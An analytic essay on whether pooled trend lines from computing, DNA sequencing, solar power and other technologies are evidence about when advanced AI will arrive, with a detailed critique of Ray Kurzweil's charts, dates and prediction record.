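# Pooling trend lines from unlike technologies as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive

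## What it means to pool trends, and when a pooled trend is evidence

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will cost or be able to do at a later date. One widely used method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of this kind and noted that the field has no generally accepted best method. Success depends on choosing a suitable curve, which is hard to do in advance.

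Forecasters also extrapolate trends in artificial intelligence (AI). An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The level people ask about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Some timelines use only measurements of AI. Others add data from computing, DNA sequencing, solar power and other technologies with clear trends, on the theory that technologies are similar enough for one's past to help predict another's future. Combining data from several technologies in this way is called pooling.

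The argument is usually that many technologies improve exponentially and AI is a technology, so AI will improve exponentially too and will match people soon. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) gave the best-known version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he describes exponential growth as a feature of every evolutionary process, including technology. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, sums up Kurzweil's claim as computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology speeding up together until they change, almost at once, what it means to be human. In a newer variant, the investment firm ARK Invest describes 2026 as part of a "Great Acceleration" in which AI, robotics, energy storage, blockchains and multiomics (the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules) get cheaper together and reinforce one another. ARK sells investments in such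 companies, so its material is better evidence that people make the argument than that the argument is sound. The think tank RethinkX claims in *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* that "disruptions of all kinds follow this same pattern", meaning the pattern by which cars replaced horses, and predicts on its *Labor* page that robots will disrupt human work over the next 15 to 20 years.

Sceptics also pool trends. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* points to human population and the number of scientific papers, both of which have begun to flatten, and concludes that AI will flatten at roughly the human level of knowledge. This is the same kind of inference as Kurzweil's, drawn from different curves.

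The argument is weakest in its claim that advanced AI will arrive "soon". Exponential improvement only means improvement by a constant percentage a year, and that percentage can be tiny. For example, the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year across the 79 years of data in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). At that rate, the cost takes about 35 years to halve.

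### Straight lines and bent ones

Equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts on an ordinary chart and equal multiples on a logarithmic one, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose a quantity grows by 40% a year, roughly the pace of the original Moore's law for transistors on a chip. It goes from 100 to 140, then 196, then 274. The amount added each year rises (40, 56, 78), so an ordinary chart shows a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic chart the points lie on a straight line, because multiplying by 1.4 adds the same height every year. In symbols, if y = a·e^(gt), then log y = log a + gt, and the slope of the line is the growth rate g.

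A straight line on such a logarithmic chart therefore shows a constant growth rate. People often conflate two meanings of acceleration. One is that the yearly additions get bigger, which happens under any steady exponential growth. The stronger claim is that the percentage growth rate itself rises, so that the line bends upwards. Kurzweil makes the stronger claim, based on charts in which the doubling time of computer speed per dollar fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, which means that annual growth rose from about 26% to 100%.

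Steady exponential growth has no special moment that could supply a date. The "knee" where the curve seems to take off moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs a unit for measuring AI and a level in that unit that counts as human-level, and curves for solar panels provide neither.

Pooling can also produce acceleration that is absent from every trend in the pool. Suppose two technologies both start at an index of 100, and one improves by a steady 5% a year and the other by a steady 50%. Their average grows by 27.5% in the first year. After ten years, the fast one stands near 5,770 and the slow one at 163, and the average is growing by almost 49% a year. Neither technology has accelerated, but the fast one now makes up most of the average. A chart of "technology in general" built this way would therefore show progress speeding up for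 purely arithmetical reasons.

### What exactly gets pooled

The word covers at least four different operations, and they support quite different conclusions.

A forecaster can pool the slopes of trend lines. The slope here is the improvement rate, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost or performance (negative when cost is falling). For example, a forecaster with three years of data on a new battery might adjust the estimated rate towards the rates at which older batteries got cheaper. This gives a better estimate of the new battery's improvement rate.

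A forecaster can pool forecast errors from many technologies without pooling their slopes. The forecaster extrapolates each technology's trend from some point in the past, checks how far off the extrapolations were, and uses the spread of the errors to set a realistic margin around a new forecast. Farmer and Lafond do this with their cost database. Their central forecast for solar modules uses only solar data, while the other technologies help set the width of the band around it and give reason to trust that width. Such work does not show that technologies share a common rate.

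One can pool outcomes by calculating, for example, what fraction of long-sought inventions arrived within fifty years of the first serious attempt. The result is a base rate, a probability estimated without fitting a trend line.

One can also pool all the trends into a single claim, that technology as a whole is speeding up and each chart shows one effect of that process. Kurzweil and ARK use trends this way. This is by far the most ambitious of the four uses, because if the claim is true, a chart of sequencing costs bears directly on AI. It also needs the most support, since several rising lines aren't enough to show that a common process exists.

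### How far to lean on the group

*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026), a tutorial on statistical modelling, describes the standard options for how much other technologies should count when estimating one technology's slope. Complete pooling assumes that one parameter generated all the data, so every technology gets the same slope. No pooling estimates each technology's slope from its own data alone. Partial pooling lies between the two. It gives each technology its own slope but assumes that the slopes come from a group distribution with a mean and a spread.

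The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* works through the usual classroom example of pooling, radon gas in American homes. Some counties have dozens of measurements and some have two. An average of two houses can be far too high by chance, so it makes sense to pull that county's estimate towards the average of the rest and leave the estimates for well-measured counties almost unchanged.

For a technology's improvement rate the rule reads:

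pooled slope = w × (own slope) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of slopes between technologies, and s is the standard error of the technology's own slope. The weight w rises towards 1 when technologies differ a lot (large τ), because the group average is then a poor guide to any one of them, and falls towards 0 when the technology's own record is short or noisy (large s). The biostatistician Patrick Breheny gives the equivalent formula for the weight on the group average, 1 − w, in lecture slides. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) uses the same ratio to combine a series' own forecast with a pooled one.

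The squared standard error, s², is the squared volatility divided by m, the number of yearly changes. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average. In Farmer and Lafond's table, DRAM, the working memory in computers, had an improvement rate of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38 over 36 yearly changes. For illustration, τ is 0.2 and the group average is −0.10, close to the average of the improving technologies in that table. The last two columns show what the pooled estimate would be if a record of each length had shown the same −0.45 rate.

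| Yearly changes on record | Standard error s | Weight w on own slope | Pooled slope | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.58 | −0.30 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.73 | −0.36 | 30% |
| 36 | 0.06 | 0.91 | −0.42 | 34% |

DRAM's own history carries 91% of the weight when it has 36 changes. With five, the number Farmer and Lafond use in most of their tests, its weight falls to 58% and the group carries the other 42%. So pooling helps most when a series is short, as most measures of AI capability are. The exact weights are uncertain. The slopes in the actual table have a spread closer to 0.15, which would cut DRAM's own weight at five changes from 58% to 44%. Costs that fell unusually fast one year also tend to do so the next, so the simple formula for s makes short records look somewhat more reliable than they are.

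None of this arithmetic checks whether the group is the right one. Suppose that, with five changes on record, a forecaster pools DRAM with other hardware instead. Transistors, hard drives and laser diodes in the same table average −0.48, and the pooled slope is about −0.47, which makes memory more than a hundred times cheaper over ten years. The estimate of −0.30, from pooling with a list that is mostly industrial chemicals, makes it about twenty times cheaper. The DRAM data and the method are the same in both cases. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026) compares pulling every series towards one common average with pulling each towards the average of its own cluster, to see what the choice of target contributes. Nobody has settled which cluster AI belongs in.

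### Ten curves that count as fewer than two

Ten charts on a slide look like ten pieces of evidence. They would be, if whatever pushed one curve up or down left the other nine alone. When curves move together, the effective number of independent trends is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of curves and r is the average correlation between them. The formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent quantities divides the variance by n; when each pair has correlation r, the variance shrinks only by the factor above. Ten curves with an average correlation of 0.6 give 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more hardly helps. Fifty curves with the same correlation also count as about 1.6, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r, which here is 1.67.

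r has to be the correlation between two trends' departures from their trend lines, which is high when a bad decade for one tends to be a bad decade for the other. If r is calculated from their levels instead, any two rising lines correlate almost perfectly, and every pair of trends looks like a duplicate.

There is good reason to expect the trends on the popular lists to be correlated, because cheaper computing contributes to so many of them. Computers assemble the fragments that a DNA sequencer reads, turn a brain scanner's raw signals into pictures, and run the simulations engineers use to design the next generation of chips. Farmer and Lafond observe that hard drives depend on physical factors unrelated to transistor density, so their improvement is an independent fact, but that computers need mass storage, which ties the two technologies tightly together. A chart of processors, memory,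 storage, sequencing and scanning may therefore largely show progress in computing. The correlation of 0.6 is an illustration, not a measurement, but presenting ten curves as ten confirmations assumes a correlation of zero, which is surely further from the truth.

### Ceilings

Exponential growth in a finite world stops at some point, and people usually expect it to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Its common mathematical form is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is nearly identical to L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt), a plain exponential. The ceiling and midpoint then affect the curve only through the product L·e^(−kt₀), so we can't use early data to distinguish a low ceiling that growth will reach soon from a high one it will reach much later, even though fitting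 software will still return an estimate of the ceiling.

People have often predicted plateaus too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve) collects examples: United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, official forecasts that, year after year, predicted a plateau in solar deployment, and an early-2026 attempt to fit a flattening curve to AI capabilities, which the next model exceeded. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy (Wagenvoort, 2026), also finds biases in the standard ways of estimating such curves. The Astral Codex Ten list is hand-picked, though, and it includes one trend that clearly did level off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h.

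The essay recommends Lindy's law for a forecaster who knows nothing about the mechanism behind a trend. This rule of thumb says that a process will go on for about as long as it already has. If AI's current era began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, so the rule gives even odds that the trend will last at least seven more and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it will break within two. This is also a form of pooling, because it puts every process of unknown cause into one group. It estimates how long a trend will last, but not what level AI will have reached by then.

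### Which cases, and which are missing

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Every forecast by analogy uses one, stated or not. AI could belong among information technologies, among all products with a cost record, or among grand scientific goals that researchers announced decades before anyone reached them, and each choice gives a different number. AI resembles each group in some respects, so similarity alone can't decide between them. A narrow class has few cases and a noisy base rate, while a wide one has many cases of doubtful relevance. The DRAM example involved the same trade-off, but here there is no formula to settle it, and forecasters who apply base rates to AGI disagree mostly about which class to use. They should at least choose the class before seeing what number it gives.

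Survivorship bias is the error that arises when the data include only technologies that succeeded or kept improving. Suppose that 30 of every 100 technologies keep up exponential improvement for twenty years. If a compiler draws ten examples from those 30, all ten are successes, and a reader who sees only the list infers that such improvement always lasts, when the true rate is 30%. This can happen without dishonesty. Firms and statistical offices keep long records of products that stayed on the market, and authors choose famous cases, which are famous because they worked. Technologies also drop off the lists after they stop improving. Airspeed would have been a good example in the early 1960s but seldom appears now. Careful studies can leave out failures for good reasons. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear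 electricity, whose cost rose. They stated that they wanted to study improving technologies. The error arises when someone else cites the remaining 53 as a sample of technology in general.

### Would the list look any different?

The test for each case that follows is whether the list of trends would look different if AI were near than if it were far.

It is Bayes' rule in plain words. Let "near" mean AGI within ten years and "far" mean not for fifty. Then

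odds of near to far, after seeing the list = odds before × P(list | near) / P(list | far)

If the list was about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change, however impressive the charts are. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks there was a 90% chance of being able to assemble such a list if AGI is near and an 85% chance if it is far. The probability of "near" then rises from 50% to 51.4%. An estimate as high as 85% is reasonable because trends like these don't seem to depend on when AGI arrives. Photovoltaic modules, for example, have fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would have done otherwise in a world where AGI takes until 2090. Survivorship bias pushes the fraction even closer to 1, because someone who looks for rising curves will find ten of them in either world.

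Whether pooled trends are good evidence depends on the conclusion drawn from them. A record of past forecasting errors may not help establish whether AGI is near, but it can still be good evidence of how wide the margin around an AI extrapolation should be, as long as AI forecasts err in the way forecasts for other technologies have. A list of technologies chosen without regard to their trends could support the view that exponential improvement is common, which has some bearing on the shape of AI's path but much less on when advanced AI will arrive.

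Some trends are evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Measurements of AI itself are the obvious candidates. The price of computation is another, since developers train and run AI on computers. If AGI takes some very large amount of computing, a faster fall in price makes that amount affordable sooner. But this argument relies on computing being an input to AI, and it needs only the computing trend. Trends in solar panels and sequencing machines would need their own connection to AI's arrival to count as evidence too.

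## Ray Kurzweil's charts of computing, DNA sequencing and brain scanning

Kurzweil began collecting trend data around 1980 to help him time his inventions. He had come to think that most inventions fail because they appear before the technology they depend on is ready or after the opportunity has passed. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, recalls wanting to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. By 2001 he had developed this planning tool into a theory of technological progress, the law of accelerating returns.

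Kurzweil has said since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and since 2005 that the Singularity will come around 2045. He defines the Singularity as the point when people merge with AI and become so much more intelligent that we can't now picture what follows. His case for these dates is a useful test of pooling because it combines the price of computing, which AI clearly depends on, with curves from biology, communications and engineering that are much less directly connected to AI.

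### The argument of the 2001 essay

Kurzweil's argument starts from feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, so better tools speed up improvement. People also spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The growth rate itself then rises, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve and runs out. He argues that engineers then switch to a new method, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. By his count, computing had already passed through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, with carbon nanotubes as a leading candidate. Critics object that exponential growth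 exhausts its resources, as happens when rabbits reach a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that the resources behind technological growth are knowledge and human ingenuity, which don't run out in the same way. Because he regards all technology as an evolutionary process, he applies the same pattern to DNA sequencing as to chips.

He also writes the feedback as equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. In modern notation his model is

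V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together, these two equations make W grow exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂e^(gt)V. The growth rate of W is then c₁c₂e^(gt), which rises every year.

Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on the equation V = c₁W, under which a given addition to knowledge always produces the same improvement in computers, however advanced they already are. He considers this conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But the easy improvements usually come first. As *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out, progress can only keep accelerating if capabilities accumulate faster than difficulties do, and Kurzweil's equations don't include the difficulties.

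The claim about paradigms rests on a narrower range of evidence than it seems to. Its clearest evidence is four transitions from one technology to the next, all within computing. The airspeed record shows that such a series of transitions can end.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main chart plots 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century by their speed in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fits this formula to the data:

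calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives 10⁻⁵ for 1900, about 10⁹·⁴ for 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023. On a logarithmic chart the curve bends upwards throughout.

Other data suggest a single jump followed by steady exponential growth. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing*, found only small gains in the century before the Second World War, perhaps a factor of ten, then a sharp speed-up around the war and average growth of close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002. A smooth accelerating curve can also fit this history fairly well, but it gives very different forecasts. From 2001 to 2023, steady growth of 50% a year multiplies computing power per dollar by about 7,500, while Kurzweil's formula multiplies it by 2.4 million.

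The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, makes a related complaint about Kurzweil's plots of chip scaling, where one very old data point from before silicon bends the fitted curve upward. Luu adds that semiconductor engineers at the time expected the recent burst of unusually fast progress to end, for technical reasons that the curve did not show.

Kurzweil's claim that computing has improved faster than exponentially has some support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports faster-than-exponential growth in long records that run from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends his chart to 2023 and argues that estimates of a doubling every two to three years are a poor guide to the future. The long-run acceleration may well be real,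 but it is less clear that a forecaster in 2001 should have expected it to continue.

### The curves from outside computing

The 2001 essay, the 2005 book and the 2010 self-assessment add curves from many other fields. Some are part of the argument about AI, and others are included to show how widely the law applies.

| Curve | Rate Kurzweil gave | Role in forecasting AI |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Cost per base pair halves every year | Precedent for faster brain scanning |
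| Brain scanning | Resolution and data double every year | Source of the software |
| Miniaturisation | 5.6 times smaller in each dimension per decade | Makes tiny brain-scanning robots possible |
| Wireless communication | Power doubles every 10 to 11 months | None in setting the dates |
| Internet | Number of computers connected doubles every year | None in setting the dates |
| Human lifespan | Almost half a year added every year | None |

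Kurzweil's lifespan curve was badly wrong. He predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. Luu notes that at the time it was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up.

By Kurzweil's count in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997% after 2005, a factor of roughly 33,000. That is a far bigger improvement than computing made over about the same period. It is still very little evidence about AI, because cheaper sequencing doesn't make computers better at reasoning.

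Kurzweil has also changed which technologies he thinks the law covers. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology". By 2010 he was restricting it to information technologies, in reply to critics who had asked why razors had gone from two blades to four but not to eight. He answered that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology", but that medicine had just become one.

The narrower version of the law is easier to defend but harder to use as a reference class. If a field joins the class when its progress turns exponential, the class will by definition contain only exponential trends. Leaving out the many technologies that improve slowly is survivorship bias. AI is an information technology on any reading, so the law still covers it. But the law concerns price, performance and capacity, such as calculations per dollar or bits per second. It includes nothing about how many calculations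 a machine needs in order to think, or when anyone will write the program.

Productivity is a broader check on whether technology as a whole is accelerating, because it reflects every kind of innovation in proportion to its economic importance. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, American productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. Those figures stop before the recent wave of AI, and productivity statistics can miss the value of free services. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that technology in general had been accelerating for a century.

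People still argue from trends in many technologies. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, in *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), extends the computing trend to 128 years and writes that Moore's law "is why we have economic growth and an accelerating pace of progress". He sees its effects in start-ups working on cars, aerospace, energy and chemicals. On this account, cheap computing drives the other fields, so their progress adds little independent evidence about computing or AI.

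### How he got the dates

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. His formula for how much computing $1,000 will buy reaches that rate late in 2023, and he gives the date as "around the year 2023".

The later dates in the essay come from the same formula, which puts the price of a brain's worth of computing at one cent in 2037. By 2049, $1,000 buys as much computation as ten billion brains, Kurzweil's figure for the whole human race, and by 2059 one cent buys the same amount. The price curve and the brain estimate are enough to reproduce all four dates.

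Errors in the estimate of the brain's computation have a small effect on the formula's 2023 date because computing power grows so quickly in the formula. If the brain needs ten times more computation than estimated, the date is only about three years later, and if it needs a hundred times more, about six. With slower growth, the same uncertainty about the brain would shift the date by much more.

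Kurzweil (2005) derives the 2045 date in "Setting a Date for the Singularity", a passage in the computing capacity chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, before the chapters on brain scanning, genetics and nanotechnology. *Halfway to the Singularity* sets out the calculation. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the computers made in one year will together perform 10³⁵. All human brains combined perform about 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will have a billion times humanity's biological capacity. The two computing figures imply sales of a billion $1,000 machines, or about $1 trillion, a year.

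Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts suggests that the number makes some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but asks why the events he predicts for the early 2030s wouldn't be transformative enough. A threshold of one million would bring the Singularity forward by about seven years at the growth rates in his 2001 formula.

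Kurzweil gives two explanations for his prediction of human-level intelligence by 2029. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says he made it in 1999 using his computing-price data. In an interview, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he ties the date to the completion of efforts to reverse engineer the human brain. The two explanations are consistent if affordable hardware arrives in the early 2020s and the software takes a few more years.

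Deleting the curves for DNA, communications, miniaturisation and lifespan would therefore not change the 2045 date or the hardware part of the 2029 date. Biology and nanotechnology matter a great deal to Kurzweil's picture of life after 2045, in which people connect their brains to computers, but he didn't use them to calculate the date. Brain scanning is the only non-computing trend that could plausibly affect an AI date.

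### Brain scanning was supposed to supply the software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls fast hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he preferred to get the software by copying it from the brain. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. He pointed to a working computer model of part of the human auditory system as an early success. He also argued that the task was smaller than it looked, because the genome has to specify the brain's initial design and holds only about 100 million bytes once its repetitions are removed.

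The non-computing curves bear on Kurzweil's forecast for brain scanning. Scanners were already getting sharper, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by around 2030. The miniaturisation trend lends this some support. At 5.6 times smaller per decade, a device one millimetre across in 2000 would be about six micrometres across in 2030, slightly smaller than a red blood cell. Kurzweil also expected brain scanning to speed up as DNA sequencing had. Critics had said that reading the genome would take thousands of years, but the project finished slightly early.

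This is a clear example of pooling, with one technology's trend used to predict another's, and the analogy is weak where it matters most. The genome project was finished when researchers had read a fixed number of letters, but a complete brain scan would be only the raw material for the software. Somebody would still have to understand how the brain computes, and a curve of scanner resolution doesn't measure progress on that.

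The language models of the 2020s came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil deserves some credit for mentioning a similar route in 2001, when he wrote that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the century's second decade, and that we could then have them read "all of the world's literature". But he called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario", and he meant his curves to support that route.

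Kurzweil earlier treated advanced brain technology as a source of human-level AI, but in his 2024 book he treats it as one of the results. He now presents deep learning as already re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and expects superhuman AI to help engineers build connections to the neocortex.

### How the predictions turned out

Kurzweil put many dated predictions into his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so his record can be checked. Stuart Armstrong organised the best-known check of the predictions for 2009, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false.

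Nine of the eighteen volunteers did the work, making 531 assessments. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* explains that each received the statements in a random order so that nobody could choose the easy ones. Assessors were told to allow predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. They were not to penalize obvious predictions or give vague ones the benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded nearly the same list but could pick which statements to work on. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

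| Graders | Predictions for | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The percentages in the first and third rows are shares of all the grades given, so they don't mean that 42% or 24% of the statements came true. The difference is large for 2019. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* reanalyses the data and finds that "true" was the most common grade for only 14 of the 105 statements, and that just eight had an average grade better than "weakly true".

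Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 a score of 86%. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he marked 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Luu, by contrast, graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and arrived at 7%.

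Most of the gap comes from how the graders read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also predicted telephones that translate speech, and he points out that such apps were popular by December 2009. His general defence is that he made predictions by decade, so one that comes true a few years late is essentially right. That is a fair defence of his grasp of where technology is heading, but a poor one of his ability to predict dates.

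Armstrong's verdict is milder than his percentages might suggest. He calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", since many of the predictions were specific enough that guesses would rarely have been right. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reached much the same view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. But nobody knows how an informed rival would have scored on the same statements. The statements also aren't independent, and neither are the trend lines. Slower progress in computers can make predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software fail together.

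Armstrong published totals but no score for each field, so there is only partial evidence about where Kurzweil did best. The five 2019 predictions that every grader marked false were all about virtual reality and lifelike projection. One reader who had graded earlier predictions commented under Armstrong's post that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. This is one person's impression, though the failed lifespan forecast is consistent with it. If the reader is right, Kurzweil's predictions were weakest in some of the fields whose curves he offered as support.

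*Halfway to the Singularity* defends Kurzweil as usually right about direction but too optimistic about speed, because many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. If that pattern held, his 2029 date for human-level AI would be too early. A fixed delay of ten years would move the date to 2039. If everything took twice as long as he expected, human-level AI would arrive in 2059, sixty years after 1999 instead of thirty.

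### The price of computing since 2001

Both of Kurzweil's dates depend mostly on the trend in computing price. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every 16 months, or growth of nearly 70% a year, which is very fast compared with almost any other technology. But his 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period.

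*Halfway to the Singularity* compares Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 with the data in his own appendix and finds that $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the predicted 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his computing chart bent upwards, but in 2024 he described it as "a roughly straight line", meaning steady growth.

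That change undermines the calculation behind 2045. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023 and that figure kept doubling every 16 months, it would reach Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain around 2033, ten years late. By 2045 it would be about 10¹⁹, ten million times less than the 10²⁶ he needed, and it wouldn't reach 10²⁶ until the 2070s. Extra spending couldn't close that gap, because adding 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity in 2045 would mean buying about $10 quintillion of computers in a single year, roughly 100,000 times the size of today's world economy.

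Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity" and keeps the date of 2045. Something dramatic may still happen around then, perhaps because AI speeds up research. But that would be a different argument, and extrapolating the price of computing no longer gives that year.

### Two readings of 2029

The 2029 date for human-level AI looks much better. When Kurzweil published it in 1999, many people in the field thought human-level AI would never arrive. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast was around 2060. The forecast on the website Metaculus was between the 2040s and 2050s while he was drafting his latest book, but had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and was at times as early as 2026. In late 2026, leading AI researchers name similar years. On the favourable reading, Kurzweil used a price chart to predict what most specialists recognised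 only after AI systems had started to do remarkable things.

Kurzweil may have the right year for partly the wrong reasons. Computing in 2023 was about a hundred times more expensive than he had predicted, and the software didn't come from scanned brains. AI companies made up for the higher price by spending billions of dollars on computers, whereas his forecast was about what a person could buy for $1,000. His errors may have cancelled out. He may also have been lucky, because many futurists have published dates for human-level AI, and we now pay most attention to the one that current opinion has moved towards.

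Forecasters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Kurzweil's milestone is a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges question a computer and human volunteers by text and try to identify the computer. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test.

I think the favourable reading is too generous to the method, but it has some merit. Cheaper computing made modern AI possible, and Kurzweil took that trend seriously decades before most people did. If human-level AI arrives close to 2029, that will be evidence in favour of forecasting AI from the inputs it depends on. It will be much weaker evidence for pooling, because a forecaster in 1999 who had never seen the curves for DNA sequencing, wireless communication or lifespan could have picked the same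 year.

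## Fifteen lists of historical milestones on one chart

Kurzweil also argues that the acceleration began billions of years before computers. In the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each dot shows how many years ago an event happened on the horizontal axis and how many years passed before the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. About two billion years separate the first life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The dots in between fall close to a straight line.

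Kurzweil calls this chart "Countdown to Singularity". He chose its events himself, and his source notes, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite mostly research papers on fossils and early humans. To show that the line doesn't depend on his choices, he drew a second chart with fifteen lists from two articles by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. A third chart merges thirteen of the lists into one set of "canonical milestones". AI is not a milestone on any of the three charts.

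### How Modis collected the lists

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, explains that he began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics suspected bias in the choice, so he looked for other people's lists. He found twelve in books, reference works and university web pages, and added one of his own, partly because the others had little on the twentieth century. A reviewer then pointed him to a list by Richard Coren. Kurzweil's fifteenth list is the merged set from Modis's 2003 article.

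| List | Events | Latest event before the present day |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar | 47 | Renaissance |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | Voyage of Columbus |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 16 | Modern humans |
| University of Arizona | 17 | Early humans |
| Paul Boyer, biochemist | 25, two of them in the future | Modern science |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk, physicists | 23 | *Homo sapiens* |
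| Jean Heidmann, *Cosmic Odyssey* | 12 | Copernicus and Galileo |
| Symposium at UCLA | 18 | Humans |
| Phillip Tobias, palaeoanthropologist | 23 | Writing |
| David Nelson, biochemist | 22 | Modern humans |
| Göran Burenhult, *The First Humans* | 23 | Art |
| *From Lucy to Language* | 14 | *Homo sapiens* |
| Modis, 2002 | 25 | Internet and human genome |
| Richard Coren | 13 | Digital computing |
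| Modis, 2003 (merged) | 27 | Internet and human genome |

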